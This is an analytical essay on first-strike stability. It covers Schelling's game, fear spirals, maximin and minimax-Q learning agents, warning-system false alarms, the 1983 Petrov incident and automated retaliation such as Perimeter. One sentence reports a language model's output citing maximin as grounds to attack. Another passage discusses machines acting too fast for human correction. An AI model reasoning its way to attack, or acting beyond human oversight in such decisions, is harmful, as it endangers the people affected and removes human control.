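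A simple count gives the same figures. Only one power can strike first, so three powers' chances of striking first add up to at most 100%. The chance that another power strikes first, summed over the three, is therefore at most 200%, so it cannot be above 67% for all of them. With more powers, each has more possible attackers, and the guarantee requires a higher threshold. A lower threshold removes the guarantee but does not make war inevitable.

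O'Neill notes that Powell's result also assumes complete information, meaning that the sides know each other's payoffs. This is a demanding assumption because governments in a nuclear crisis often conceal what they would be willing to suffer. Wagner (1991), in *Nuclear Deterrence, Counterforce Strategies, and the Incentive to Strike First*, allowed for hidden information. His models concern counterforce strategies, which aim at the opponent's weapons. Such a strategy can be rational even if it does not make a state confident enough to attack, provided it convinces the opponent that the state might strike first as a last resort.

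Bracken and Shubik (1993), in *Crisis stability games*, solved two more detailed versions of a then-recent model of escalation. The best strategy could change from holding back to striking first, depending on the game's structure and how good or bad each outcome was. So although Powell disproved the general claim that a first-strike advantage must make a nuclear crisis unstable, whether a particular crisis is stable depends on its details.

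### What brings the spiral back

Schelling could produce a spiral by assuming that the householder and the burglar were nervous rather than calculating. Suppose that each man's chance of firing is 5% plus four-fifths of the other's chance. Each chance then raises the other until both reach 25%. A shock that raises the starting figure to 10% raises the final one to 50%. O'Neill describes a later model by the economist Barry Nalebuff that applies similar reasoning to governments' beliefs, in which some outside event in a crisis sets off the rise.

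Schelling found that a group of rational people could behave in the same way as nervous men, who may not be rational. A cabinet might have nine ministers, one of whom would vote to attack if the estimated danger were above 10%, another if it were above 20%, and so on up to 90%. At an estimated danger of 35%, three ministers favour attack, and they win the vote only if at least four of the other six are absent. At 45%, four favour attack and need only two absences. A little more fear thus makes an attack more likely without making it certain. If the other government also decides by vote, its ministers will see the increased danger and become more likely to vote for attack themselves. This can happen even if every minister is rational and open about his views. A warning system that gives more false alarms when it is set to miss fewer attacks can produce a similar spiral.

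Baliga and Sjöström's models also have a spread of thresholds, but in them it describes the different opponents a side might be facing. Their sides don't know which opponent they have met, whereas Schelling's know all they need to about each other. Keeping Schelling's 20% risk of irrational attack and changing only the thresholds of the other sides makes the effect of this difference clear.

| Thresholds of the sides that are not irrational | Share of all sides attacking in the end |
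|---|---|
| All at 50%, and everyone knows it | 20% |
| Hidden, spread evenly from 40% to 60% | 20% |
| Hidden, spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 100% |
| As in the row above, but a fifth of all sides never attack | 50% |

The average threshold is 50% in each of the first three rows, but in the third, some sides have thresholds below 20%, and the irrational sides are enough to frighten them into attacking. This raises the share attacking to 36%, which frightens others and raises it to 49%, and so on until everyone attacks. The result would be the same even if only 1% of sides were irrational. In the second row, nobody's threshold is low enough for the process to start, so secrecy alone does not cause a spiral.

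In the first two rows, mutual attack is also possible if both sides expect it, so peace still depends on Schelling's assumption that they will choose the better outcome. In the last two rows, only one outcome is possible. Baliga and Sjöström found that fear determines the outcome when the sides' private characteristics are independent and spread widely enough. A link between these characteristics can make fear worse. If both sides want the same oil field, for example, a side that values it highly has reason to suspect that the other does too. But if the link is very close, each side can judge the other from its own position, and little uncertainty is left.

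The fourth row shows the effect of opponents that never attack. Schelling raised this possibility in a footnote, noting that the burglar might have wet ammunition or have forgotten to load his gun. He expected this possibility to calm both men, and Baliga and Sjöström's benign spiral works in a similar way.

On both views, fear needs something to start it, but the views differ on how much. In Schelling's game, the risk of an unprovoked attack has to reach a known opponent's threshold, while in the spiral models a very small risk can be enough if the possible opponents form an unbroken chain, each slightly different from the next.

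Which model fits two real opponents depends on how likely each is to attack without being afraid, how accurately the other can judge this, and whether either could plausibly have a threshold close to that risk. Military forces give some evidence, because a state that would lose most of its weapons in a surprise attack has more reason to strike early. A leader's private willingness to accept war is harder to judge, and a change of government can make it uncertain again even if no weapon has moved. It also matters whether the decision is made by one person or by several with different thresholds, and whether anyone is certain to refuse.

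These questions limit what Fearon's point about 1914 can prove. The European powers had lived at peace with the same weapons, so those weapons alone probably did not rule out every possible deal. But a crisis can change what governments believe about one another within days, so the earlier peace does not show that fear played no part in the war.

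## The view that a planner should assume the worst

So far, each side has had some estimate of P, the probability that the other will attack. But a government may have no estimate it trusts, especially if its rival has reasons to hide its intentions. It could instead plan for the worst the rival could do. In choosing between striking and waiting, it would then follow the maximin rule, which compares only the worst outcome of each action.

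### Why some realists plan on capabilities

Realism is a school of international relations that explains state behavior mainly by competition for security and power. Brooks (1997) observed in *Dueling Realisms* that some realists, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer, assume that states respond to the mere possibility of war, whatever its probability. He found several reasons for this in their work. War can destroy a state, so a single mistake may be fatal. Intentions are, in Mearsheimer's words, "impossible to divine with 100 percent certainty", and a benign government may later become malign. No higher authority will rescue a state, so it can rely only on its own precautions. A planner who accepts this reasoning looks at what a rival's forces could do and gives little weight to what the rival seems to want.

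This is mainly an argument for being ready to fight. Waltz used it to explain why states try to match their rivals' forces, and he accepted that some states neglect their defences for other goals, at their own risk. Other realists go further. If a rising power might one day become aggressive, worst-case reasoning favours prevention, which means crippling it while that is still possible. In Schelling's game, the same reasoning favours striking at once, because players cannot prepare without attacking.

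Engineers have a similar reason for caution. A controller that works acceptably under the worst conditions in its specification will do at least as well under all the others, even if its designer was wrong about how often each would occur. In game theory, a player's security value is the highest payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that engineers who train machines for the worst case are maximising this value.

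### The maximin rule applied to the game

In Schelling's game, a side that attacks gets h if the other waits and 0 if the other also attacks, so its worst outcome is 0. A side that waits gets 1 if the other also waits and −h if the other attacks, so its worst outcome is −h. A maximin planner chooses the option with the better worst outcome, so it attacks whenever h is above 0.

The maximin planner attacks even when being struck first would do it little extra harm. If h is 0.05, being caught waiting is only 0.05 worse than a war in which both sides strike. A planner who maximises expected payoff would wait until the chance of attack rose above 95%, but the maximin planner attacks without any evidence that the other side will. It gives up 0.95 if the other side would have waited, in order to gain 0.05 if the other side would have attacked. If the true chance of attack is 2%, waiting has an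 expected payoff of about 0.98 and attacking about 0.05.

Two maximin planners attack each other and get 0 each instead of 1. Neither gets less than its guaranteed payoff, and each one's attack seems to justify the other's caution. One such planner is enough to cause a war if its opponent knows how it plans, because the opponent then expects an attack and does better by attacking too.

Even a few maximin planners can make other sides more aggressive. In Baliga and Sjöström's game, a side loses c if it attacks and d if it is attacked while waiting. A maximin planner compares the worst outcomes, −c for attacking and −d for waiting, and attacks if c is below d. In the example with m at 0.1, d at 0.9 and c spread evenly from 0 to 1, the fear spiral ended with half of all sides attacking. If every side followed the maximin rule, 90% would attack, because each would treat an attack on itself as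 certain from the start.

Suppose that only a tenth of sides follow the rule, and everyone knows this but can't tell which ones. The share attacking rises from 50% to 64%. The other nine-tenths still estimate probabilities and maximise their expected payoffs, but 61% of them now attack because they have more reason to fear an attack.

### Two milder rules

A less extreme planner might have an estimate p of the chance of attack but distrust it. It could give some weight, e, to the worst case and the rest to the expected payoff based on p. In this game, the worst case for both actions is that the other side attacks. The planner therefore acts as if the probability of attack were

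p + e(1 − p).

It strikes when this figure is above the attack threshold, 1 − h, which happens when

e > (1 − h − p) / (1 − p).

Suppose the planner's estimate is 2%. If h is 0.5, the planner attacks once it gives the worst case a weight of more than about 49%. If h is 0.9, a weight of about 8% is enough, so a planner that gives 90% of the weight to its 2% estimate would still attack.

Another rule, minimax regret, uses the two losses that Schelling compared: 1 − h for a mistaken attack and h for a mistaken decision to wait. Each loss is the planner's regret, or how much better the other action would have done. The planner ignores the odds and chooses the action with the smaller maximum regret, so it attacks only when h is above 0.5, the same limit as under risk dominance.

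The limit applies to a planner that must choose a single action. If it can choose at random, it minimizes its maximum expected regret by attacking with probability h. At h = 0.05, it would still attack one time in twenty.

The table shows what each rule recommends to a planner who puts the chance of attack at 2%.

| Rule | h = 0.05 | h = 0.5 | h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected payoff | Wait | Wait | Wait |
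| 20% weight on the worst case | Wait | Wait | Attack |
| Minimax regret, without randomising | Wait | Either | Attack |
| Maximin | Attack | Attack | Attack |

A planner using minimax regret is less restrained if being caught would be a disaster. Suppose again that a successful surprise is worth 0.5, but the side caught waiting gets −9. The regret is now 0.5 for a mistaken attack and 9 for a mistaken decision to wait, so the planner attacks. This is close to what realists mean when they warn that one error may be fatal.

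But a planner can take a fatal error seriously without ignoring probability, because the ordinary attack threshold with these payoffs is already only about 5%. High stakes alone do not lower the threshold, since multiplying every payoff in the table by a thousand would leave it unchanged.

### How learning agents acquire the rule

At least one language model's output has cited maximin as the reason for attacking in a game of this kind, but programmers can also build the rule into how a machine learns. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. A standard method, Q-learning, estimates the value, Q, of each action in each situation, including later rewards at a discount. Ordinary Q-learning treats any other agent as part of the environment.

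Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, adapted the method to zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The resulting algorithm, minimax-Q, keeps a separate estimate for each combination of the agent's action, a, and its opponent's action, o. It gives a situation s the value

V(s) = max<sub>π</sub> min<sub>o</sub> Σ<sub>a</sub> π(a) Q(s, a, o),

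where π(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a. For each way of mixing its actions, the agent works out which reply would hurt it most. It then chooses the mixture that does best against its most damaging reply.

Assuming the worst works well in a contest. Littman tested minimax-Q on a soccer game on a four-by-five grid, in which a clever defender can block any attacker who always makes the same move. After a million steps of training, he froze each policy and trained a new opponent to beat it. The two minimax-Q policies still won 35% and 37.5% of their games, while the two trained by ordinary Q-learning never scored.

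In Schelling's game, the same formula leads straight to war. Suppose the agent waits with probability q and attacks otherwise. Its expected payoff is

- if the other side waits: h + q(1 − h)
- if the other side attacks: −qh

The other side's attack is always the worse case, so the agent maximizes −qh by setting q to 0. This means it always attacks, and the value of the game is 0.

Playing the game repeatedly doesn't help. Suppose each round leads to another and the agent values a reward at nine-tenths of the same reward one round earlier, the discount Littman used. Unbroken peace is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. But a minimax-Q agent assumes the worst about the next round too and values it at 0, so a peaceful round now is worth only 1 to it.

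A peaceful opponent can't lead the agent to expect peace either, because minimax-Q keeps no record of how often the opponent attacks. But the agent does have to learn how bad an attack is. Littman's program initially values every combination of actions at 1. In a one-round game, an agent that had met only peaceful opponents would never correct the values for being attacked, so it would keep waiting. Once it had learned the real payoffs from some attacks, it would strike every time, even after many later peaceful encounters.

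Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, judged minimax-Q "no longer well motivated" when the players' interests are not completely opposed. They described an alternative agent that estimates the other player's behaviour from past play and maximises its own expected payoff. After two attacks in a hundred rounds, such an agent would estimate P at 2%, and with h at 0.5 it would wait.

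They also discussed Littman's later algorithm, Friend-or-Foe. Its "friend" version assumes that the players will reach the outcome that is best for both, while its "foe" version uses the minimax value. Each was meant for a different class of games, but Schelling's game with h between 0 and 1 belongs to both classes, because both sides like peace best and mutual attack is an equilibrium in which each side would gain if the other stopped attacking. If the designer labels the opponent a friend, the machine values the game at 1 and waits, but if the designer labels the opponent a foe, it values the game at 0 and attacks.

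Littman and Csaba Szepesvári later proved that minimax-Q converges to the correct values in zero-sum games. Games in which interests are partly shared turned out to be much harder. Littman wrote in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* that it was not clear whether such games could be "meaningfully solved".

### Training against an imaginary enemy

Engineers also train machines for the worst case when there is no real opponent. Robust reinforcement learning prepares an agent for conditions that differ from those in training, such as a slippery floor or a faulty sensor. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical aim as finding the policy with the highest expected reward in the least favourable of a chosen set of environments.

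One widely used method, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), trains an agent alongside an adversary that learns to push it with limited forces wherever it is weakest. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) describes this as a zero-sum game, because the adversary's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the method produces more cautious agents, including walking robots that keep their centre of gravity low. It is practical for complicated tasks but gives no formal guarantee of robustness. *UACER* (2025) explains that training can also be unstable because the agent and the adversary take turns adapting to each other.

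RARL is one of 17 robust methods in the library that Chen and colleagues released in October 2026. They compared 14 robust methods with 6 standard ones under 220 kinds of disturbance, using a scale where fixed reference results set the 0 and 100 points. The robust methods led by an average of 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances and 5.1 points under the most severe. Both groups scored lower as the disturbances became more severe.

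These tests do not reproduce the main difficulty in Schelling's game, which is that a state preparing to strike may frighten its opponent into striking. A robot that braces against the wind does not make the wind blow harder.

A robust agent's caution also depends on how wide a range of possibilities its designer makes it consider. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) studies agents that consider every probability distribution within a fixed distance of their best estimate. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

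Suppose an agent estimates the chance of attack at 2%. If the permitted distance is 0.08, it must allow for a chance of up to about 10%, which is the attack threshold when h is 0.9. If the distance is 1.27, it must allow for up to 50%, the threshold when h is 0.5. If the distance is about 3.9, or ln(1/0.02), it must allow for certain attack. From there on, the agent maximises its smallest possible reward, as a maximin planner does. An engineer who increased the permitted distance to make a machine safer could therefore cause it to attack when it would otherwise have waited, without any change in its estimate of the danger.

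### When the worst case favours waiting

A maximin planner attacks only if attacking improves its own worst outcome. In chicken, it holds back. With the payoffs Garrido-Merchán uses, a player who gives way gets at least 2, while one who doesn't may get 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, the maximin planner attacks, but so does a planner who maximises expected payoff. Maximin is most harmful in a stag hunt, where it makes both sides give up an outcome they prefer and could have kept.

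Secure retaliation on both sides can also remove the maximin planner's reason to attack, which is part of the case for second-strike forces. If each side could absorb an attack and still destroy the attacker, the worst outcome would be destruction whether a side struck or waited, so the two actions would tie. A planner who broke the tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes would wait, because waiting could still lead to peace.

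But a very small difference in payoffs can break the tie in favor of attacking. In the earlier example of extremely destructive weapons, peace survived small differences in information. A maximin planner would still attack there, because both sides striking was worth −4.9 and being struck while waiting was worth −5.

The rule is most useful in zero-sum games. An opponent trying to win such a game will do whatever hurts you most, so assuming the worst is a good prediction. Garrido-Merchán notes that the security value is also what each player gets at equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, and that this does not carry over to other games. In Schelling's game, an opponent can hurt a side that waits only by hurting itself, because it gets h by attacking and would get 1 by keeping the peace. At h = 0.05, it would lose 95% of the value of peace by attacking, so a planner who expects an attack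 needs some reason to think the opponent is frightened, mistaken or after something the table leaves out.

### The possible and the probable

Brooks argued that a rational government should consider how likely a war is, since almost any war is possible. Many realists already reason this way, and he called their approach "postclassical realism". In their work, the chance of war depends on factors such as whether technology favours the attacker, how hard the terrain is to cross, and whether conquest would be profitable. They favour preventive war only if a rising rival is reasonably likely to become aggressive.

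He also pointed out that precautions cost money, and that a state that always puts its immediate military safety first may neglect the economy that has to pay for its forces later. In his account, the Soviet Union did this until the mid-1980s, while Britain in the mid-1930s accepted more military risk to protect its economy. A worst-case planner might cite the British example in support of more caution, given what happened in 1940. But the Soviet example shows that there can be more than one worst case, and that a state that guards against an immediate war may be weaker ten years later.

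Brooks did not think the absence of a world government was enough to make states assume the worst. Waltz's theory also had to assume that leaders are unusually fearful, and Brooks left open whether they are. He suggested that psychology might explain why leaders would assume the worst, because people will pay far more to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from 10% to zero than from 20% to 10%. If so, the theory might describe how governments behave without showing that they are right to behave that way.

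Realists reply that governments can't obtain the probabilities they would need. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, Rosato (2014) argued that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) responded in *Correspondence*, and Rosato later wrote a book arguing that states routinely lack the information that would convince them their rivals mean no harm.

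Gestures of goodwill may not supply this information. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe what realists call a "Goldilocks problem". Even a peaceful state may not dare to show restraint when doing so is dangerous, but when it is safe, an aggressive state can show restraint too and wait for a better opportunity.

Kydd answered that two states can start with something small. In his model, they play the same game twice, with lower stakes the first time. Benign states like mutual cooperation best, while hostile states would rather exploit a partner who cooperates. If the first stakes are too low, hostile states cooperate to win trust for the second round, while if the stakes are too high, benign states are afraid to cooperate. Between these levels, only benign states cooperate, so a state that cooperates shows that it is benign.

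The range between these levels depends on t, the initial chance that the other state is benign. With the payoffs Yoder and Haynes give, and t below one half, the first stakes must be between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t) times the second stakes.

| Initial chance that the other state is benign | First stakes that reveal its type, as a share of the second |
|---|---|
| 20% | 40% to 67% |
| 10% | 20% to 25% |
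| 2% | 4.0% to 4.2% |

Kydd was right that a suitable level always exists, however little the states trust each other. But at 2% it would be very hard to find, even if both governments knew the payoffs exactly. Yoder and Haynes tested the model in the laboratory and found that signals helped benign players cooperate, though less often than the model predicts and with more difficulty when initial trust was low. They concluded that rational states could not ignore such signals and always assume the worst, but real leaders might.

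Even if Rosato is right that intentions are hard to read, that doesn't mean a planner should treat an attack as certain. The planner only needs to know whether the chance of attack is above or below the threshold. At h = 0.05, it can wait without knowing whether the chance is 1% or 60%, since both are below the threshold of 95%. At h = 0.9, it has to be confident that the chance is below 10% in order to wait, so Rosato's doubts become much more serious.

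Kydd's solution is also least available when the advantage of striking first is greatest. It needs a first round in which a state's mistake about its opponent would not be disastrous. Two governments may have many such rounds over years of negotiation, but perhaps none once their forces are on alert and a surprise attack could destroy one side's ability to fight.

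## Warning systems and decisions at machine speed

Schelling found that fear did not compound between two calculating players who knew the odds and could only attack or wait, but that it did once he gave each player an imperfect warning system. An operator may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for an attacking plane and set off a strike. With a fixed budget, a side can usually make one error rarer only by making the other more common.

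A frightened but rational side can therefore go on preferring peace and never order an attack, but tell its operators to act on less evidence. Schelling pointed out that this makes the side more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its opponent more to fear and a reason to act on less evidence too.

### The trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms

The model uses four probabilities for each side:

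- R, the warning reliability, is the probability that the side recognises a real attack in time to avoid being caught waiting.
- B, the false-alarm probability, is the probability that its system reports an attack that is not happening and sets off a strike. B = f(R), where f rises with R.
- A is the probability that the side attacks for any other reason, such as irrationality.
- P is its total probability of attacking, which is A + B − AB.

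The payoffs are those of Schelling's simpler game, except that a surprise attack now succeeds only if the victim's system misses it. If a subscript c marks the opponent's figures, a side that means to wait can expect

V = (1 − P)(1 − P<sub>c</sub>) + P(1 − P<sub>c</sub>)h(1 − R<sub>c</sub>) − (1 − P)P<sub>c</sub>h(1 − R).

The three terms cover peace, surprising the opponent and being surprised. If both attack, each gets 0.

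Each side sets R to make V as large as possible, taking the opponent's current P<sub>c</sub> and R<sub>c</sub> as given. The best setting satisfies

f′(R) = P<sub>c</sub>h(1 − B) / [(1 − P<sub>c</sub>)(1 − h(1 − R<sub>c</sub>)) − P<sub>c</sub>h(1 − R)].

Here f′(R) is the rate at which false alarms rise as the side makes its system more reliable. The top of the fraction is the benefit of a little more reliability. Recognising an attack saves h, but only if the opponent attacks and the side has not already struck because of a false alarm. The bottom is how much more the side would have got by waiting than by striking mistakenly. A more dangerous opponent makes the top larger and the bottom smaller, so the side accepts more false alarms.

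The side's own A does not appear in the formula. If it is going to attack anyway, its warning system makes no difference.

### When the adjustment settles and when it runs away

Suppose that h is 0.9 and B = R², which describes a very crude warning system. It has a 25% chance of causing a strike by false alarm when set to recognise half of all attacks, and is certain to cause one when set to recognise every attack. If A is 5% for both sides, each does best with R at about 20% and B at 3.9%. Each side's total chance of attacking is then 8.7% instead of 5%.

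Suppose a crisis raises A to 10% or 12% for both sides. In each round, each side resets its system in response to the other's latest setting. The table gives each side's total chance of attacking.

| Round of adjustment | A rises to 10% | A rises to 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Before either side adjusts | 13.5% | 15.4% |
| 1 | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| 2 | 22.7% | 29.2% |
| 3 | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| End | 29.2% | 100% |

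At 10%, the increases shrink and the process settles, but by then false alarms have almost tripled the original danger. At 12%, the increases continue until both sides are certain to strike. The tipping point is between 11% and 12%.

In both cases, neither side ever decides to attack. In every round, each side would rather wait than order a strike, and its government could truthfully say so even as its operators acted on weaker and weaker evidence.

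Whether the adjustment settles depends on how strongly each side responds to the other. If each adds half a percentage point of false-alarm risk for every point the other adds, a small disturbance fades, but if each adds more than a full point, it grows. Schelling's condition for settling is that the two responses multiplied together come to less than 1, so a calm side can make up for a nervous one.

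Greater alertness also has a calming effect, because a mistaken strike gains less against an opponent that is hard to surprise. In the example with A at 5%, a side facing an opponent with no warning system would set R at 32%. Once the opponent has a system too, both sides settle at 20%.

Schelling also considered a case in which each side knows what the other's equipment can do but not what instructions its operators have, so neither can see the other's settings. The settings the two sides would reach if each could see and adjust to the other's are still an equilibrium in this case.

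### Why two sides may do better without warning

When two equal sides use the same system, each is as likely to surprise the other as to be surprised, so those two terms cancel. Each side's expected payoff is then (1 − P)², which false alarms can only reduce. Schelling concluded that when such sides have identical arrangements, both do best with no warning system.

In the example with A at 5%, each side's expected payoff is 0.90 when neither has a warning system and 0.83 when both do. But if only one side installs a system, its payoff rises from 0.90 to 0.91, while its opponent's falls to 0.72. Each side therefore has a reason to install one, and both end up worse off. The choice of whether to install a system is a prisoner's dilemma, even though the choice between attacking and waiting is still a stag hunt.

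The conclusion holds only if each side would still prefer to wait when it has no warning at all, which here requires A to be below 10%. At 12%, both would attack deliberately. If one side is much more likely than the other to attack without provocation, the other may want some warning even if its opponent gets the same system. The model also assumes that the only response to a warning is to strike. A side that could use the warning to shelter its forces would lose much less from a false alarm.

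Better equipment does not always help either. Suppose engineers halve the false alarms at every setting, so that B = R²/2. With A at 5%, both sides respond by raising R from 20% to 29%, and B rises slightly, to 4.1%. Schelling called improvements that leave both sides worse off "perverse innovations". With A at 12%, however, the same improvement stops the runaway, and each side's chance of attacking settles at 26%.

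One of the main arguments for using AI in early warning is that it would reduce both missed attacks and false alarms. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) explains that supporters expect this because AI can process far more data than people can under pressure. Even if they are right, governments still have to choose how to use the improvement, and they may use much of it to make warning systems more sensitive rather than to reduce false alarms.

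### The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov, the key officer on duty, thought a computer error had caused the alarm and did not report it to his superiors. Schwartz and Horowitz note that a report could have led the Soviet leadership to order immediate retaliation.

A false alarm counts towards B only if it causes a strike, so B depends on people like Petrov as well as on sensors. It can be reasonable to disbelieve an alarm. For example, suppose a hypothetical system detects 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of nights without an attack. If the chance of attack on an ordinary night is 1 in 10,000, an alarm is genuine less than 1% of the time. This is below the 10% threshold for attacking when h is 0.9, so the side should wait.

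If a crisis has raised the chance of attack to 5%, an alarm from the same equipment is genuine 83% of the time, and the side receiving it should strike. An officer who already expects an attack therefore has good reason to believe the alarm, so suspicion between the two governments affects how he interprets it.

The 1983 case doesn't show how often another officer would have made the same choice, or whether the leadership would have believed the report. An officer who distrusts alarms in general will reject real ones too, so R will fall along with B. He improves the trade-off only if he can tell false alarms from real ones better than the equipment can, perhaps because he knows its faults or can check another source.

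### How much time a side needs

Checking takes time. As an illustration, suppose that a side can safely wait if

time an attack needs to disable it > time to verify the attack + time to respond.

To verify a warning, a side has to establish whether an attack is happening. It may also want to know what the opponent intends, since a single missile could be an accident or the work of a rogue commander. The times below are invented and in minutes.

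| | Attack disables the side | Check sensors | Check intentions | Respond | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 30 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Faster response only | 30 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 14 |
| Faster attack only | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 | −15 |
| Everything faster except checking intentions | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | −2 |

Automation helps if it speeds up the defender's response and hurts if it speeds up the attack. In the last row, the defender has two minutes too little time, even though its machines respond almost at once. It could make up the time by not asking what the opponent intends, but asking might be the only way to discover an accident.

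Computers can compare sensor readings very quickly, but a call to another government takes as long as the people at each end need to answer, find out what happened and decide whether to believe each other. Governments can have trouble reaching even their own officials. Arms Control Today's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* describes exercises and real missile alerts over the past decade in which the US president's key advisers were often not notified in time. Sometimes none of them joined the call, leaving the president alone with the head of Strategic Command, who gives the briefing on nuclear options.

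A side that fails the timing test has a reason to strike only if the chance of attack exceeds its threshold. But it has more to lose by waiting than a side that passes, and less opportunity to find out that the alarm is false.

A side whose forces can survive an attack can respond afterwards, however fast the attack is. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, discuss the worry that AI could find an opponent's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or enable a missile defence that nothing gets through. They cite Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and would be hard for even a superintelligent system to overcome. But they add that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

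### One-in-a-million errors

Machines can also make many more decisions than people. If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm each time it decides, the chance of at least one over a million independent decisions is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 63%.

A group of officers making one such decision a day would take about 2,700 years to reach a million, while a machine making one a second would take less than twelve days. Keeping the chance of any false alarm over a million decisions to 1% would require an error rate of about one in 100 million.

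Schelling left time out of his model but recognised the problem in a footnote. He noted that missed attacks are counted per attack, while false alarms should be counted per unit of time. A warning system that runs all year can therefore build up a large risk of false alarms, even if no attack ever comes.

The 63% figure assumes that errors are independent, but errors in successive readings from the same sensor usually aren't. In the extreme case, one hidden flaw affects either all million decisions or none of them. If the chance that the flaw exists is one in a million, the chance of any false alarm across all of them is also one in a million.

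Independence matters even more when one system checks another. Two independent systems that each err once in a million decisions will both err on the same decision about once in a trillion. If both rely on the same faulty data, the second adds little protection.

A person can also reduce the risk by reviewing only the alarms instead of all million decisions. An officer who rejected 99 of every 100 false alarms would cut the chance of a mistaken strike from 63% to about 1%. But he could do this only if the system gave him time to examine each alarm and he did not simply trust the machine.

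### The case that speed removes second thoughts

The international relations scholar James Johnson worries that computers may act too fast for people to notice and correct a mistake. Schwartz and Horowitz combine his argument with automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too much and stop questioning its conclusions. They cite Paul Scharre, who studies military AI, among others on this danger. A future officer in Petrov's position might not question an alarm even with enough time to do so.

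Engineers also have almost no real examples of a nuclear attack with which to train a warning system, because two nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war. They can test whether the system ignores seagulls, but they have to simulate an attack, and the simulation reflects their own ideas of how an enemy would behave.

Schwartz and Horowitz use the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010 as an analogy. Automated trading systems wiped about $1 trillion off the value of shares within minutes. The crash makes it plausible that machines reacting to one another could do great damage before anyone understood what was happening. A trader who expects others to sell also has a reason to sell first.

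But the market recovered, while nothing could fully undo even a single nuclear explosion. Lower prices also attract buyers, which helps slow a crash, and a stag hunt has no similar check. A stock exchange can suspend trading for everyone at once, but no authority can stop the forces of two hostile states. The analogy therefore supports the claim that fast interactions can escape human control, but it gives little evidence of how often this would happen with military systems.

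Speed can also give leaders more time to think. A system that recognises an attack ten minutes earlier gives them ten more minutes, provided that they don't use the improvement to delay interpreting the warning or to shorten the response. In a 2019 work with Horowitz and Velez-Green, Scharre also argued that autonomous systems can have stabilising effects, some of them through better warning. The effect depends on whether governments automate the detection of an attack or the decision to answer it.

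### Automatic retaliation and the Soviet Perimeter system

The case for automating part of the response is that leaders who know that retaliation will follow an attack have no need to launch early. The Soviet Union developed such a system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, during the Cold War. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it worked as follows once someone had switched it on:

1. A network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors looked for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
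2. If the sensors detected one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the Soviet leadership.
3. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders were too.
4. It then passed authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

Perimeter was only partly automatic, and a false warning like the one in 1983 could not by itself have set it off, because the system required an explosion. A leader who trusted it could ignore a doubtful alarm without giving up the chance to retaliate.

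Assured retaliation can also make a surprise attack less attractive. Suppose that h is 0.9, but that each side has an automatic system with a 50% chance of retaliating after a surprise attack, and that retaliation lowers the attacker's payoff by 2. A successful surprise is then worth 0.9 − 1, or −0.1. Retaliation doesn't reduce the victim's losses, so being caught waiting is still worth −0.9, and the attack threshold rises from 10% to 55%.

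Some American strategists want a similar system. Lowther and McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need one because hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave so little time to respond. Few scholars agree. Cox and Williams, who see several uses for AI in nuclear deterrence, insist that accountable people should make every decision to use nuclear weapons.

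An automatic system deters only if the other side believes in it. In experiments with UK Members of Parliament and two samples of the British public, Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes threats more believable. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries not to take certain military action to help Estonia. The researchers randomly varied whether the threat was ambiguous, explicitly nuclear, or explicitly nuclear and backed by an automated launch system.

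Explicit threats were more credible than ambiguous ones and made participants more willing to give in. All three studies also produced some evidence that automating an explicit threat made it more credible or more effective, but the results were inconsistent. Compared with an ambiguous threat, an automated one made the public see Russia as more dangerous, favour higher military spending and be less willing to support nuclear disarmament. Members of the public also thought automation made an accidental launch more likely, but the MPs did not.

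These results are only indirect evidence for the argument behind Perimeter, because the threat in the experiments protected an invasion, while Perimeter was meant to answer a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz compare their scenario to chicken, in which a driver who throws away the steering wheel can frighten the other into swerving. In a stag hunt, giving up control in the same way could frighten the other side into attacking. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automated launch systems, and they warn that their findings may give governments a reason to build them.

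Whether such a machine calms a rivalry depends on how the opponent weighs the machine's reliability against the risk of an accident. In the example above, suppose the opponent thinks the machine raises the chance of being attacked from 2% to 17%. That is still far below the new threshold of 55%, so the opponent waits. But if it thinks it can disable the machine first, a surprise attack is worth 0.9 again and the threshold falls back to 10%. The 17% chance of being attacked is now above the threshold, so the opponent has a reason to strike that it would not have had without the machine.

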